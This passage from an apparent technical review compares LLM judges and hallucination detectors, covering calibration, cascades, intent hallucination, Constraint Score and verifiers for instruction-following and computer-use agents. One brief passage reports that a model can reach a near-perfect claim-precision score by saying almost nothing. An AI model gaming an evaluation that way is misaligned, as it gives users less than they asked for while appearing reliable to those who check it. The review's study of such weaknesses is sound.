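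| Self-contradiction | A text says that a promise to a dying man led to a novel, then that a bet did. | ContraDoc, ROSCOE | 538 / 1,108 |
| Breach of instructions | A user asks for text without spaces, and the answer contains spaces. | IF-RewardBench | 1,600 / 694 |

"Conflict with context" includes unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones, because RAGTruth's labels include both. "Breach of instructions" covers violations of explicit requirements, which are only some of what this reference calls mistakes of intent.

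For each kind of error, the judges received a definition and an instruction to ignore the other kinds. A "sound" item is therefore free of the kind being tested but may contain another. Some answers appear in two tasks, so the 9,852 items come from 8,460 distinct records. Liu, Xue and colleagues used one prompt per kind and didn't test other wordings. In the labelling study by Valjakka and colleagues, changing the prompt's wording changed the results a great deal.

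### Accuracy on each kind

The table shows balanced accuracy. It includes Jev because other studies discussed below tested it too.

| Kind | gpt-6-sol | Best decision model | Jev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual contradiction | 81.6% | 78.9% (pplx) | 75.0% |
| Fabrication | 82.0% | 82.7% (gpt-6-luna) | 80.7% |
| Conflict with context | 82.65% | 82.66% (pplx) | 82.5% |
| Self-contradiction | 77.1% | 73.3% (pplx) | 69.0% |
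| Breach of instructions | 78.9% | 71.1% (pplx) | 61.8% |

The gap is almost zero on conflicts with context and widest on instructions, at nearly 8 percentage points. The comparison slightly favors the decision models, because the middle column shows the best of five, chosen after the results were in. Still, pplx is the best decision model on four of the five kinds of error, and the cheapest.

As noted earlier, gpt-6-sol and pplx score nearly the same on context but make opposite errors. gpt-6-sol misses 5.9% of the hallucinated answers and flags 28.8% of the sound ones, while pplx misses 31.5% and flags 3.2%.

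A judge that is lenient on one kind of error can be strict on another. Jev missed 49% of the self-contradictions in ContraDoc and 81% of those in ROSCOE, but it wrongly flagged 56% of the answers that followed their instructions. gpt-6-luna wrongly flagged 89% of those answers and 70% of the sound answers about documents. At its default threshold, it would be nearly useless for either task, although it did best on fabrication.

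### How many flags would be right

Hallucinations make up 35% of the RAGTruth answers in this test, which is probably far more than in many real products. If r is the share of answers that are hallucinated, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = r(1 - m) / [r(1 - m) + (1 - r)f].

The earlier example used r = 0.05. The table adds other rates, again assuming that each judge's miss and false-alarm rates stay the same.

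| Share of answers hallucinated | Flags right, gpt-6-sol | Flags right, pplx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 5% | 15% | 53% |
| 31.4% | 60% | 91% |
| 35.3% (the test itself) | 64% | 92% |

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) labelled 800 answers from real conversations and found hallucinations in 251, a measured rate of 31.4%. The conversations date from April to August 2023, so the rate for current assistants could be very different. The rate also depends on what people ask, and reached 60% in conversations about mathematics.

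gpt-6-sol and pplx have the same balanced accuracy, but gpt-6-sol catches an extra 25.6% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags an extra 25.6% of the sound ones. When 5% of answers are hallucinated, there are 19 sound answers for each hallucinated one, so gpt-6-sol raises 19 extra false alarms for each extra hallucination it catches. At that rate, it is the better choice only if a missed hallucination does more than 19 times the harm of a false alarm. When 31.4% of answers are hallucinated, the threshold falls to about 2.2 times.

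For all these rates, a judge flags an answer when it rates "hallucinated" as the more probable label. A developer could make pplx miss fewer hallucinations by lowering the probability required to flag an answer, but this would also cause more false alarms.

### When a judge's confidence is wrong

A judge's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. A judge is *calibrated* if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7, and so on. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). A tester sorts n verdicts into bins by confidence and computes

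ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b - mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b.

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with confidence 0.95, of which 51 are right (85%), and 40 with confidence 0.65, of which 26 are right (65%). Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10 in the first bin and equals it in the second. Weighting each gap by the bin's share of the 100 verdicts gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

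A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't indicate which verdicts are wrong. For example, a judge that always reports 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0. Liu, Xue and colleagues therefore also used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The figures below are averages over the five decision models.

| Kind | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE | AUROC of confidence |
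| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual contradiction | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.70 |
| Fabrication | 0.08 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| Conflict with context | 0.07 | 0.093 | 0.74 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.13 | 0.136 | 0.70 |
| Breach of instructions | 0.14 | 0.145 | 0.64 |

Confidence was least reliable on instructions, where the decision models were also furthest behind gpt-6-sol. An operator who trusts confident verdicts would therefore be least protected on the kind of error where the models make the most mistakes.

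The two OpenAI models were the most overconfident. gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 on 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Clef gave that much confidence on only 25% of its verdicts, which included 10% of its errors. gpt-6-sol had to write down its own estimate, whereas the decision models return probabilities through their interface, so its confidence figures aren't fully comparable with theirs. But gpt-6-luna also returns probabilities that way, and it had the worst ECE of the six, at 0.187. On answers about documents, it was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

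The dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15%. A vendor's claim that its model is calibrated is therefore of little use unless the model is tested on the buyer's own material. Ibrahim and Zaki found that Jev's calibration also varied between tasks when it labelled social-science texts. Its median expected calibration error (ECE) over 15 tasks was 0.157, which was better than 16 of 19 language models but well behind the best model's 0.066. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, its median accuracy was 81.5%. But on one task, rating empathy in peer-support conversations, its accuracy at that level of confidence was 38.3%, against a base rate of 37.1%.

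*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Jev and GPT-5.4 detect hallucinations in 200 general answers from HaluEval without any source to check against. Jev agreed with 53.5% of the human labels and GPT-5.4 with 56.0%, although their mean confidence was 0.91 and 0.96 respectively. On summaries with the source documents provided, each agreed with about 70% of the labels.

Li and colleagues also tried to correct Jev's confidence with temperature scaling, which uses a single factor to make a model's probabilities more or less extreme. They fitted the factor separately for each task on a small sample. The scaling improved the probabilities for new HaluEval answers but made them worse on both tasks that involved choosing the better of two responses.

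Some apparent overconfidence comes from wrong labels. A member of Li's team reviewed disputed labels among 240 HaluEval answers without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. Jev and GPT-6 Astra had both disagreed with the label on 26 of the disputed answers, and in 24 of these the evidence didn't support the label. Correcting the labels reduced Jev's error count from 30 to 10 and GPT-6 Astra's from 32 to 4, which reversed their ranking and made both look much better calibrated.

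### Passing doubtful answers to another judge

A *cascade* uses confidence to decide which answers need a second opinion. Liu, Xue and colleagues built cascades from the three best decision models for each kind of error:

1. The most accurate of the three judges every answer.
2. It passes on a fixed share of the answers, those on which it is least confident, to the second judge.
3. The second judge passes on the least certain of these to the third, whose verdict is final.

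They tried six shares, from 0% to 50%, at each of the first two stages, which gave 36 combinations. Choosing the best combination on the same answers used for scoring would exaggerate the benefit, so they also chose the shares on four fifths of the answers and scored the cascade on the remaining fifth. The table shows the differences in balanced accuracy from this second method.

| Kind | Order of judges | Against the first judge alone | Against gpt-6-sol |
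| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual contradiction | pplx, gpt-6-luna, Jev | +2.8 points | +0.1 |
| Fabrication | gpt-6-luna, Jev, pplx | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| Conflict with context | pplx, Jev, d1 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Self-contradiction | pplx, Jev, gpt-6-luna | 0 | -3.9 |
| Breach of instructions | pplx, Clef, d1 | +0.4 | -7.4 |

The cascade reliably beat its first judge on the first three kinds of error. Its leads over gpt-6-sol could be due to chance, but even matching that model at 1% to 3% of its cost is useful. These results may slightly overstate the cascade's performance, because the researchers chose and ordered the judges using all the answers.

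On self-contradictions, passing no items to a second judge worked best. A second judge helps only if it tends to be right where the first is wrong, and the decision models made many of the same mistakes. When pplx was compared with another decision model, both were wrong on more than half of the self-contradiction items that at least one of them got wrong.

Voting did worse than the cascade. Giving three decision models equal votes raised accuracy by about one point on the two factual kinds of error and lowered it on the other three, because two weaker judges could outvote the best one. Similarly, when Ren and colleagues tested open language models on real conversations, none of their three voting panels had a higher F1 than the best single model, Qwen3-32B, which scored 63.9 out of 100.

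#### A stronger model as the second judge

Liu, Xue and colleagues didn't test the natural remedy, which is to pass low-confidence judgments to a strong generative model for a second check. This looks promising for conflicts with context, where pplx and gpt-6-sol were both wrong on only 4% of the answers. But it would catch the hallucinations pplx misses only if pplx judged them with low confidence, since the other answers wouldn't be passed on.

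Li and colleagues ran such a cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. They fixed the confidence threshold in advance. Jev passed 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 Astra, and the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of its cost. The savings were smaller in a later test on two new, harder sets of pairs, where Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. In that test, Jev passed on 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra, and the cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at three quarters of its cost.

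Rao and Callison-Burch are more sceptical that cascades improve accuracy. They had Jev and three cheaper language models score essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. The best cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen after the correct answers were known. Cascades should therefore mainly save money, which fits Ibrahim and Zaki's results. Their cascades matched or exceeded the language model alone at a quarter to half of its cost.

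### Does the kind of error explain the gaps?

The five kinds of error come from different datasets, so differences in performance between kinds may be due to the datasets. FAVABench and HADTest allow a partial check because each contains both factual contradictions and fabrications.

On HADTest, all six judges detected fabrication better than contradiction, by 12 to 18 points. On FAVABench, three did better on fabrication and three did worse, by 5 points at most. For pplx, the advantage on fabrication was 17.9 points on HADTest (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 22.9) and -1.4 points on FAVABench (-8.5 to 5.3). The FAVABench results therefore don't establish that fabrication is easier to detect.

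The way the errors arose probably explains much of this. FAVABench contains answers from ChatGPT and Llama in which people marked the errors the models had made naturally. Xu, Hu and colleagues (*HAD*, 2025) built HADTest by having GPT-4o alter correct answers. They gave it a definition and three examples of each kind of error, and two annotators checked the results. A model told to invent something is likely to produce a conspicuous name such as "chromoflare". Liu, Xue and colleagues also counted as fabrication the statements that FAVABench labels unverifiable or subjective. On FAVABench, pplx caught 67% of the answers with outright inventions but only 35% of those with unverifiable or subjective claims.

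| Dataset | Kind | gpt-6-sol | pplx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAVABench | Factual contradiction | 67.3% | 65.2% |
| HADTest | Factual contradiction | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| FAVABench | Fabrication | 68.4% | 63.8% |
| HADTest | Fabrication | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| RAGTruth | Conflict with context | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| ContraDoc | Self-contradiction | 77.7% | 75.0% |
| ROSCOE | Self-contradiction | 65.2% | 67.2% |
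| IF-RewardBench | Breach of instructions | 78.9% | 71.1% |

#### What happens when datasets are pooled

On factual contradiction, pplx has a balanced accuracy of 65.2% on one dataset and 76.8% on the other, but 78.9% on the two combined. As with MiniCheck on RAGTruth, combining the datasets raises the score because their hallucination rates differ. FAVABench supplies 65% of the hallucinated answers in this task, and HADTest supplies 88% of the answers without hallucinations. A program that flagged every FAVABench answer and no HADTest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 76.6% without checking for errors.

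Pooling also distorts the gap on self-contradiction. gpt-6-sol leads pplx by 3.9 points when the two datasets are pooled, but by only 2.7 on ContraDoc, and it trails by 2.0 on ROSCOE. If the two datasets' scores are averaged instead, the judges are within half a point of each other. ROSCOE gives little information about which judge is better, because it contains only 89 contradictions and everything except its arithmetic problems was very hard for every judge. So the evidence that decision models are worse at finding self-contradictions is weak.

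The gap on instructions doesn't have this problem because it comes from one dataset, but we can't tell from this test whether it would appear on another. *HalluScan* (2026), which has a separate category for instruction errors, describes them as less studied than factual and faithfulness errors. Within IF-RewardBench, the gap is 2 points when the user makes a single request, 9 when the conversation has several turns, and 17 when the instructions include a system prompt, the standing orders a developer gives a model. The judges may have more trouble keeping track of requirements from several places than checking instructions as such.

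#### Differences within a kind

The tie on conflicts with context also depends on which answers are in the test. On RAGTruth's summaries, gpt-6-sol leads pplx by 82% to 72%, but on text written from data records it trails by 79% to 86%. The gap between the two detectors varies even more with which models wrote the answers. On answers from Llama 2 models, pplx scores 85% and gpt-6-sol 78%. On answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pplx falls to 54%, close to guessing, while gpt-6-sol scores 80%. The 54% may be based on few hallucinated answers, but the overall tie may still be a poor guide for a developer who wants to check a strong model's answers.

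The judges also caught RAGTruth answers more often when they contained more marked spans. pplx caught 57% of the answers with one span and 96% of those with three or more, while gpt-6-sol caught 91% and 99%. In ContraDoc, pplx caught 91% of the contradictions that researchers had made by inserting a sentence, but only 32% of those made by replacing one. These differences within a single kind of error are several times as large as most of the differences between kinds.

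### Other comparisons across kinds

Earlier studies found similar differences in what detectors do well and badly. Liu, Xue and colleagues cite *AggreFact* (2023), which found that how well detectors caught errors in summaries varied with the dataset, the model that wrote the summary and the type of error. *DiaHalu* (2024), which tested language models on dialogues, found them worse at recognising faithfulness errors than factual ones.

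Ren and colleagues report the same pattern, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They told six open models that an answer contained a hallucination and asked whether it conflicted with the facts, the user's input or the earlier conversation. The best model, Gemma-3-27B, had an F1 of 79.2 on factual conflicts and 60.1 on conflicts with the input. But factual conflicts made up 157 of the 251 cases, so a program that always answered "factual" would do almost as well on them, with an F1 of 77.0. Only 9 cases conflicted with the earlier conversation, which is too few to conclude anything.

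Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter detector, HAD-14B, to identify which of eleven kinds of error an answer contains. On HADTest, its F1 was 81.5 on invented entities, 74.5 on self-contradictions, 71.4 on contradictions of the input and 47.1 on breaches of a task's requirements. It scored lowest on factual contradictions, with 35.9 on misremembered facts and 26.9 on wrongly connected facts, which it often judged correct. Liu, Xue and colleagues found a similar order, but the two studies share a test set, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that fabrication is easier to detect.

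Their next experiment helps explain the order. Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage to the input raised F1 from 26.9 to 52.2 on wrongly connected facts and from 81.5 to 98.0 on invented entities, but only from 35.9 to 37.8 on misremembered facts. Part of the difficulty with factual errors therefore comes from missing evidence, which a developer can supply.

Li and colleagues divide the tasks differently, by whether a judge can reach a verdict just by reading the text or has to work it out. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra at checking short answers against supplied evidence, rating chat replies and recognising harmful requests. It trailed by 7.0 points on questions that need expert knowledge, 12.9 on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. On two of the four benchmarks, the gap between Jev and GPT-6 Astra was about the same for long texts as for short ones. On the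 other two, it was wider for long texts, by about 11 and 9 points. Li and colleagues' division would also explain the gap on instructions, where a judge may have to collect requirements from several messages and test each one. But errors of the same kind can fall on either side of this division. A wrong date in a summary and a wrong total calculated from a table both conflict with the source, but a judge needs arithmetic only to detect the wrong total.

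## Detecting mistakes about what the user asked

An answer can be true and well supported without being what the user wanted. Hao, Yu and You (2025) call this an *intent hallucination* in *Beyond Facts*. They describe two forms: omission, where the model ignores part of the request, and misinterpretation, where it responds to something the request doesn't contain.

Their examples come from GPT-4o. In the first, a user asks for three European explorers, particularly from Spain, who circumnavigated the globe. The model includes Ferdinand Magellan and adds that he sailed under the Spanish flag despite being born in Portugal. In the second, a user asks for a summary of "the following article" but forgets to supply one, and the model writes a summary anyway.

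Hao and colleagues define the problem using *intent constraints*, short statements of one requirement each. A request q has a set of constraints C(q), and a sound answer depends only on that set. A model that hallucinates behaves as if it had received a different set, Ĉ(q). This set lacks the requirement about Spain in the explorers example and includes an article that doesn't exist in the summary example. A detector can't observe Ĉ(q) directly, so it has to compare the answer with C(q) and infer whether any constraints were dropped or added.

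### Intent, instructions and plans

Intent hallucination overlaps with breaches of instructions and agents' planning errors, two categories from earlier sections. The table applies the published definitions to six cases.

| Output | Intent hallucination | Breach of instructions | Planning error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A list includes Magellan when the user wanted Spanish explorers. | yes | yes | no |
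| A model summarises an article that the user never supplied. | yes | debatable | no |
| An answer does what the user asked but breaks a developer's rule. | no | yes | no |
| An agent plans to check Chiller 9 when the user asked about Chiller 6. | yes | yes | yes |
| An agent searches for flights to Berlin when the user asked for Paris. | yes | yes | no (tool use) |
| An agent builds its plan on an invented fact about a website. | no | no | yes |

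As Liu, Xue and colleagues use the term, a breach of instructions covers most omissions and also violations of rules set by a developer rather than the user. The summary of a missing article is harder to classify, because the model followed the instruction to summarise. Its mistake was to proceed without an article.

An error is classed as a planning error by where it occurs in the run, and a model that makes one may still be pursuing the user's goal. The planning errors that Qiu and colleagues inserted were unsupported premises, so their results don't show how often judges catch misread requests.

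### Why a fact-checker passes these answers

A claim pipeline would extract the claims that Magellan was born in Portugal and that he sailed under the Spanish flag from the reply about him, and both are true. The pipeline never compares these claims with the request, so better evidence about Magellan wouldn't help it detect the mistake.

The example contains a factual problem that Hao and colleagues don't mention. Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, before his expedition completed the voyage. A pipeline that also extracted the implied claim "Magellan circumnavigated the globe" might therefore flag the answer, but not because of his nationality. It would still accept "Francis Drake" as an answer, because Drake, an Englishman, did complete a circumnavigation.

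When the article is missing, a pipeline that searches the web will find support for an invented summary that contains only true statements, and so miss the mistake. A detector that checks answers only against a supplied source should correctly flag every claim as unsupported, unless the software skips the check when the source is blank.

Checking claims one by one can also reward omissions. Santillana (2026) points out in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* that the resulting score measures precision, the share of stated claims that the evidence supports, so a model can get a nearly perfect score by saying almost nothing. Santillana demonstrates this with Formula 1 data, from which a program can derive every fact that mattered to a racing decision and so identify what an answer left out. Most subjects have no such complete list of facts, but the user's request at least lists what they asked for.

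### How Constraint Score works

*Constraint Score*, the detector that Hao and colleagues propose, turns the request into a list and checks the answer against it. GPT-4o does the work in four steps:

1. It checks whether the request includes all the material it refers to. If something is missing, it stops and requests it.
2. It extracts the constraints and sorts them. Locations, times, subjects and actions are mandatory, qualifiers and quantities are important, and everything else is optional.
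3. It gives each constraint a 1 if the answer satisfies it and a 0 if not.
4. It adds up the weights of the satisfied constraints, W_s, and of all the constraints, W_t, and computes CS = 10 × W_s / W_t.

Hao and colleagues gave mandatory constraints a weight of 3, important ones 2 and optional ones 1, choosing these weights by intuition. They read a score of 9 or more as strong adherence to the request, 7 to 8 as partial adherence, and anything lower as a sign of major intent hallucination.

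Their rules give the following result for the explorers, if the requirement about Spain is the only one the list breaks.

| Constraint | Category | Weight | Satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give a list | action, mandatory | 3 | yes |
| European explorers | subject, mandatory | 3 | yes |
| From Spain | location, mandatory | 3 | no |
| Circumnavigated the globe | qualifier, important | 2 | yes |
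| Three of them | quantity, important | 2 | yes |

The total weight is 13 and the satisfied weight is 10, so CS = 10 × 10/13 ≈ 7.7. If the judge also accounts for the fact that Magellan didn't finish the voyage, the satisfied weight falls to 8 and the score to 6.2. The method therefore still needs factual knowledge, but it uses it to test whether the answer meets the user's request.

A score of 7.7 seems generous for a list that violates a mandatory requirement. The problem is worse for longer requests. With two more mandatory constraints, both satisfied, the same mistake would score 10 × 16/19 ≈ 8.4. Each constraint gets only a 1 or a 0, so a strict judge would give a list with one Portuguese explorer the same mark as a list with three. A developer who wants to catch every misread request should probably flag any answer below 10 and use the verdicts on individual constraints to see what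 went wrong.

### What the tests of Constraint Score measured

Hao and colleagues built *FaithQA*, a collection of 20,068 queries, to provoke both forms of intent hallucination. GPT-4 wrote the queries, and a language model and then human experts checked them. In 5,000 of them, the user asks for a factual list, a story or a poem that meets several conditions, and the model being tested may omit one. The other 15,068 refer to several texts, one of which the researchers removed. The ideal response to these points out that a text is missing and either asks for it or declines to answer.

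The evaluation covered seven models from 2024, using samples of 150 questions per category and difficulty level. On factual lists, the share of answers with a perfect score ranged from 20% for Mistral-7B to 57% for Llama 3 70B, with GPT-4o at 49%. When a text was missing, no model's share exceeded 29% on any task. Newer models may do much better.

The share of perfect answers is more informative than the average score. When GPT-4o had to summarise and compare three articles but received only two, it averaged 7.60, although 6% of its answers were perfect. Its stories averaged 7.99, and 38% were perfect.

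Hao and colleagues conclude that performance consistently declines as the number of constraints grows. On factual lists, the share of perfect answers fell from the easy to the hard questions in 16 of 21 comparisons and rose in the other five. The hard questions were also about less familiar subjects, so the extra constraints may not be the only cause of the decline.

#### Agreement with human scores

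Hao and colleagues tested Constraint Score against human scores for 1,000 answers, half of them factual lists and half creative writing. They did the same for a direct rating, in which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how well an answer addressed the request. The mean squared error, or average squared difference from the human scores, was 0.50 for Constraint Score and 4.72 for the direct rating. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.7 and 2.2 points.

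The direct rating averaged 0.73 points below the human scores, which is why Hao and colleagues call it biased. A constant shift of that size would account for only 0.53 of the squared error of 4.72. Most of the error comes from ratings that were too high for some answers and too low for others.

The comparison favours Constraint Score because the human scorers used the same rubric. They split each request into constraints, sorted them by importance and calculated the score. The instructions for the direct rating described the three levels of importance but apparently didn't include the formula. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can apply this rubric much as people do. It doesn't show whether the rubric reflects what users care about. Researchers could test that by having the people who wrote the requests rate the answers without the rubric. The human scores also cover only omissions, so there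 is no comparable evidence for requests with a missing text.

#### Do fact-checks work less well on larger models?

Hao and colleagues also fact-checked the factual lists and concluded that fact-checking becomes less effective as models grow. They based this on the "factual verifiable hallucination rate", their term for the percentage of hallucinated responses that are factually accurate. The larger model had a lower rate in both families that included a larger and a smaller version. The table shows averages over six combinations of topic and difficulty.

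| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 74% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 90% | 79% |

By that definition, the figures support the opposite conclusion, that a fact-check is more effective on the larger model. A fact-check misses a hallucinated answer when all the facts in it are right, so it would miss 74% of the hallucinated answers from GPT-4o-mini but only 47% of those from GPT-4o.

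The conclusion would make sense if the columns contained the share of hallucinated answers with a factual error. Hao and colleagues write that larger models gave fewer factually incorrect responses, which fits that reading. But they state the opposite definition twice, so either the definition or the conclusion must be wrong. In their fact-check, GPT-4o also had to look for factual information that the request required but the answer left out, so it could catch some omissions that an ordinary fact-checker would miss.

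Some of the answers contain evidence of the mistake. In another example, GPT-4o was asked to name festivals celebrated only in England and offered Midsummer "despite being widely celebrated in Scandinavia". A judge that has the request can catch this mistake without looking anything up.

### Judges that check explicit instructions

Constraint Score depends on a model's ability to decide whether an answer meets a requirement. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability in 22 judges, using 842 instructions with about five requirements each and 6,011 responses from 16 models. For most instructions, two annotators checked each response and a third person reviewed their disagreements. Programs checked the responses to the remaining instructions.

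General-purpose judges received a list of the requirements and decided whether the response met each one. The table shows F1 separately for the requirements that responses followed and those they violated. The last column shows Kendall's correlation, which measures how well a judge ranks several responses to the same instruction. It is 1 for the correct order, 0 for no relationship and -1 for the reverse order.

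| Judge | F1, followed | F1, violated | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

The first column overstates how well the judges perform. Responses met 74.6% of the requirements, so a program that approved everything would have an F1 of about 0.85 on followed requirements, and one that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.41 on violated ones. These baselines are approximate because Wen and colleagues calculate F1 separately for each example. Llama-3.3-70B does no better than either program. Gemini-3-Pro is clearly better than both and not far behind people.

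Judges were relatively good at checking numbers and formats, and worst at checking style and whether an answer suited a described situation. They also had more trouble with requirements that depend on each other, such as "if the text is a complaint, apologise first". Responses from stronger models were harder to judge, probably because their mistakes were fewer and smaller.

#### When nobody supplies the checklist

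In ordinary use, a judge has to identify the requirements itself. Wen and colleagues tested this by having judges compare pairs of responses without a checklist. Removing the checklist made little difference for single requests, where Gemini-3-Flash had a ranking correlation of 0.561 with it and 0.589 without it. But the model's correlation fell from 0.599 to 0.460 for conversations with several turns, and from 0.555 to 0.489 for conversations with a system prompt. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern.

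Judges can also favor responses that follow the wrong person's instructions. In about a fifth of the instructions with a system prompt, the developer's rules often conflict with the user's request and should take priority, but most judges preferred responses that obeyed the user. On these cases, the ranking correlation was -0.474 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and -0.568 for GLM-4.6, far worse than random ordering. GPT-5-mini did best, with only 0.211.

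#### One requirement at a time

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, tested judges on 3,486 single requirements, each paired with an instruction and a model's response. They started with a much larger set and discarded as too easy any requirement on which four models agreed after reading the whole checklist at once. The same four models then judged the remaining requirements one by one, and those on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, decided the verdicts on the rest, and those on which both agreed became the hard set. The table shows balanced accuracy.

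| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |

The labels limit what these scores can show. People agreed with 85.0% of the labels in a sample of 160 from both sets, so a judge with a score in the eighties may be about as accurate as the labels. o3 had the highest score on the hard set, 84.8%, but it had also helped to set the labels for that set.

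GPT-4o's weak result on the hard set matters for Constraint Score, which uses GPT-4o to test constraints and puts them all into one prompt. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain its reasoning before each verdict, its balanced accuracy was 82.2% with a separate prompt for each requirement and 70.4% with the whole checklist in one prompt. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because the first filter removed cases the checklist method handled easily, and the easy set's labels came from judging requirements one by one.

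Separate prompts also reduced disagreement between judges. With whole checklists and no explanations, GPT-5.1 scored one model's responses at 55% and GPT-4o scored them at 80%. With separate prompts and explanations, three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%. The more accurate method requires one model call per requirement.

### Did the agent do what the user wanted?

For agents, the detector has to decide whether a series of actions achieved the user's goal. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which judges agents that operate websites. Like Constraint Score, it starts by turning the request into a list of criteria, and it does so before receiving any information about the agent's actions. When a model wrote the criteria and scored the run in the same step, it adapted the criteria to the agent's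 behaviour.

Lists of grading criteria often include what Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria, which are requirements the user never stated. These cause false alarms because an agent loses points even when it did everything the user asked. A detector can therefore invent part of the request, the same mistake that the model it is checking can make. Better criteria accounted for roughly half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with people during its development.

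The verifier then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run. A separate check looks for actions that nobody requested, such as adding a warranty to an order, because a list made from the request can't cover all of them.

It also scores how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can get full marks for its work, even though it fails on the user's outcome. Without that distinction, a detector would wrongly classify the failure as a misunderstanding of the request.

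Two older judges wrongly accepted many failed runs as successes: WebVoyager accepted at least 45% of them and WebJudge at least 22%. The Universal Verifier accepted between 1% and 8%. It used GPT-5.2, while the older judges used GPT-4o and o4-mini, so the newer model may explain part of the improvement.

When an agent's work leaves a record in software, a program can inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares a hand-coded checker with a judge model on 120 completed tasks that people had also judged. Both used the same checklist, but the checker agreed with people on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items, but a task's verdict depends on several items, so a few item errors can make many verdicts wrong. A coded checker still depends on someone correctly translating the user's request into the software state it checks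 for.

### When people disagree about the request

The explorer example is ambiguous. Hao and colleagues quote the ignored requirement as "particularly from Spain" in one place and restate it as "the explorers must be from Spain" in another. Someone who reads "particularly" as a preference might accept one explorer from elsewhere. Under the rules of Constraint Score, the list with Magellan gets 7.7 if Spain is treated as a location, 8.3 if it is treated as a qualifier and 9.1 if it is treated as an optional preference. The last score counts as strong adherence. A user might also count Magellan as a Spanish explorer, since he sailed for Spain.

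Rosset and colleagues give two examples from agents' work. One user asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference is taking place, and the agent leaves out the secondary venue in Mexico City. Another asks for a table through the booking site Resy, and the agent books it through OpenTable. Their verifier judges whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It treats the main goal as most important, so a table booked on another site is acceptable unless the user indicates otherwise. This default is sensible, but it would be wrong for a user who had a Resy voucher and didn't think to mention it.

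Benchmarks contain fewer ambiguous cases than real use does, because researchers remove them. Wen and colleagues rejected instructions with ambiguous requirements, then kept only the 71.2% of ranked response pairs whose ranking two annotators both found correct and unambiguous. Pan and colleagues dropped every requirement on which their two reasoning models disagreed. Even after such filtering, a separate group of people in Wen and colleagues' test reached an F1 of only 0.744 on violations, so a perfect score may be unrealistic.

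A judge model can wrongly disagree with people even when the request is clear. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents follow written policies, two annotators disagreed on only one case, so the policies were clear to them. On the 207 cases where they agreed, they found violations in about 20%, while a judge model flagged 77%. The judge missed 4 violations and raised 121 false alarms.

A separate label for doubtful cases can help tell the two situations apart. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses one label for tasks that were impossible or broken and another for runs where the evidence doesn't settle the verdict. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently labelled 150 runs. They disagreed on the verdict or the category in 74, and people then reviewed all 74.

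The best response to an unclear request is often a question. A detector that checks answers against a list of requirements may penalise this response, because a question meets none of the requirements. Constraint Score allows for clarification when a text is missing, but it has no step for a request with two plausible readings. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which covers the training of computer-use agents, includes a verifier for what it calls critical points, where an agent should stop and consult the user. The verifier checks, among other things, whether the user has provided all the personal information the task requires. With such a check, an agent gets credit for stopping to ask for a missing passport number, but not for inventing one.
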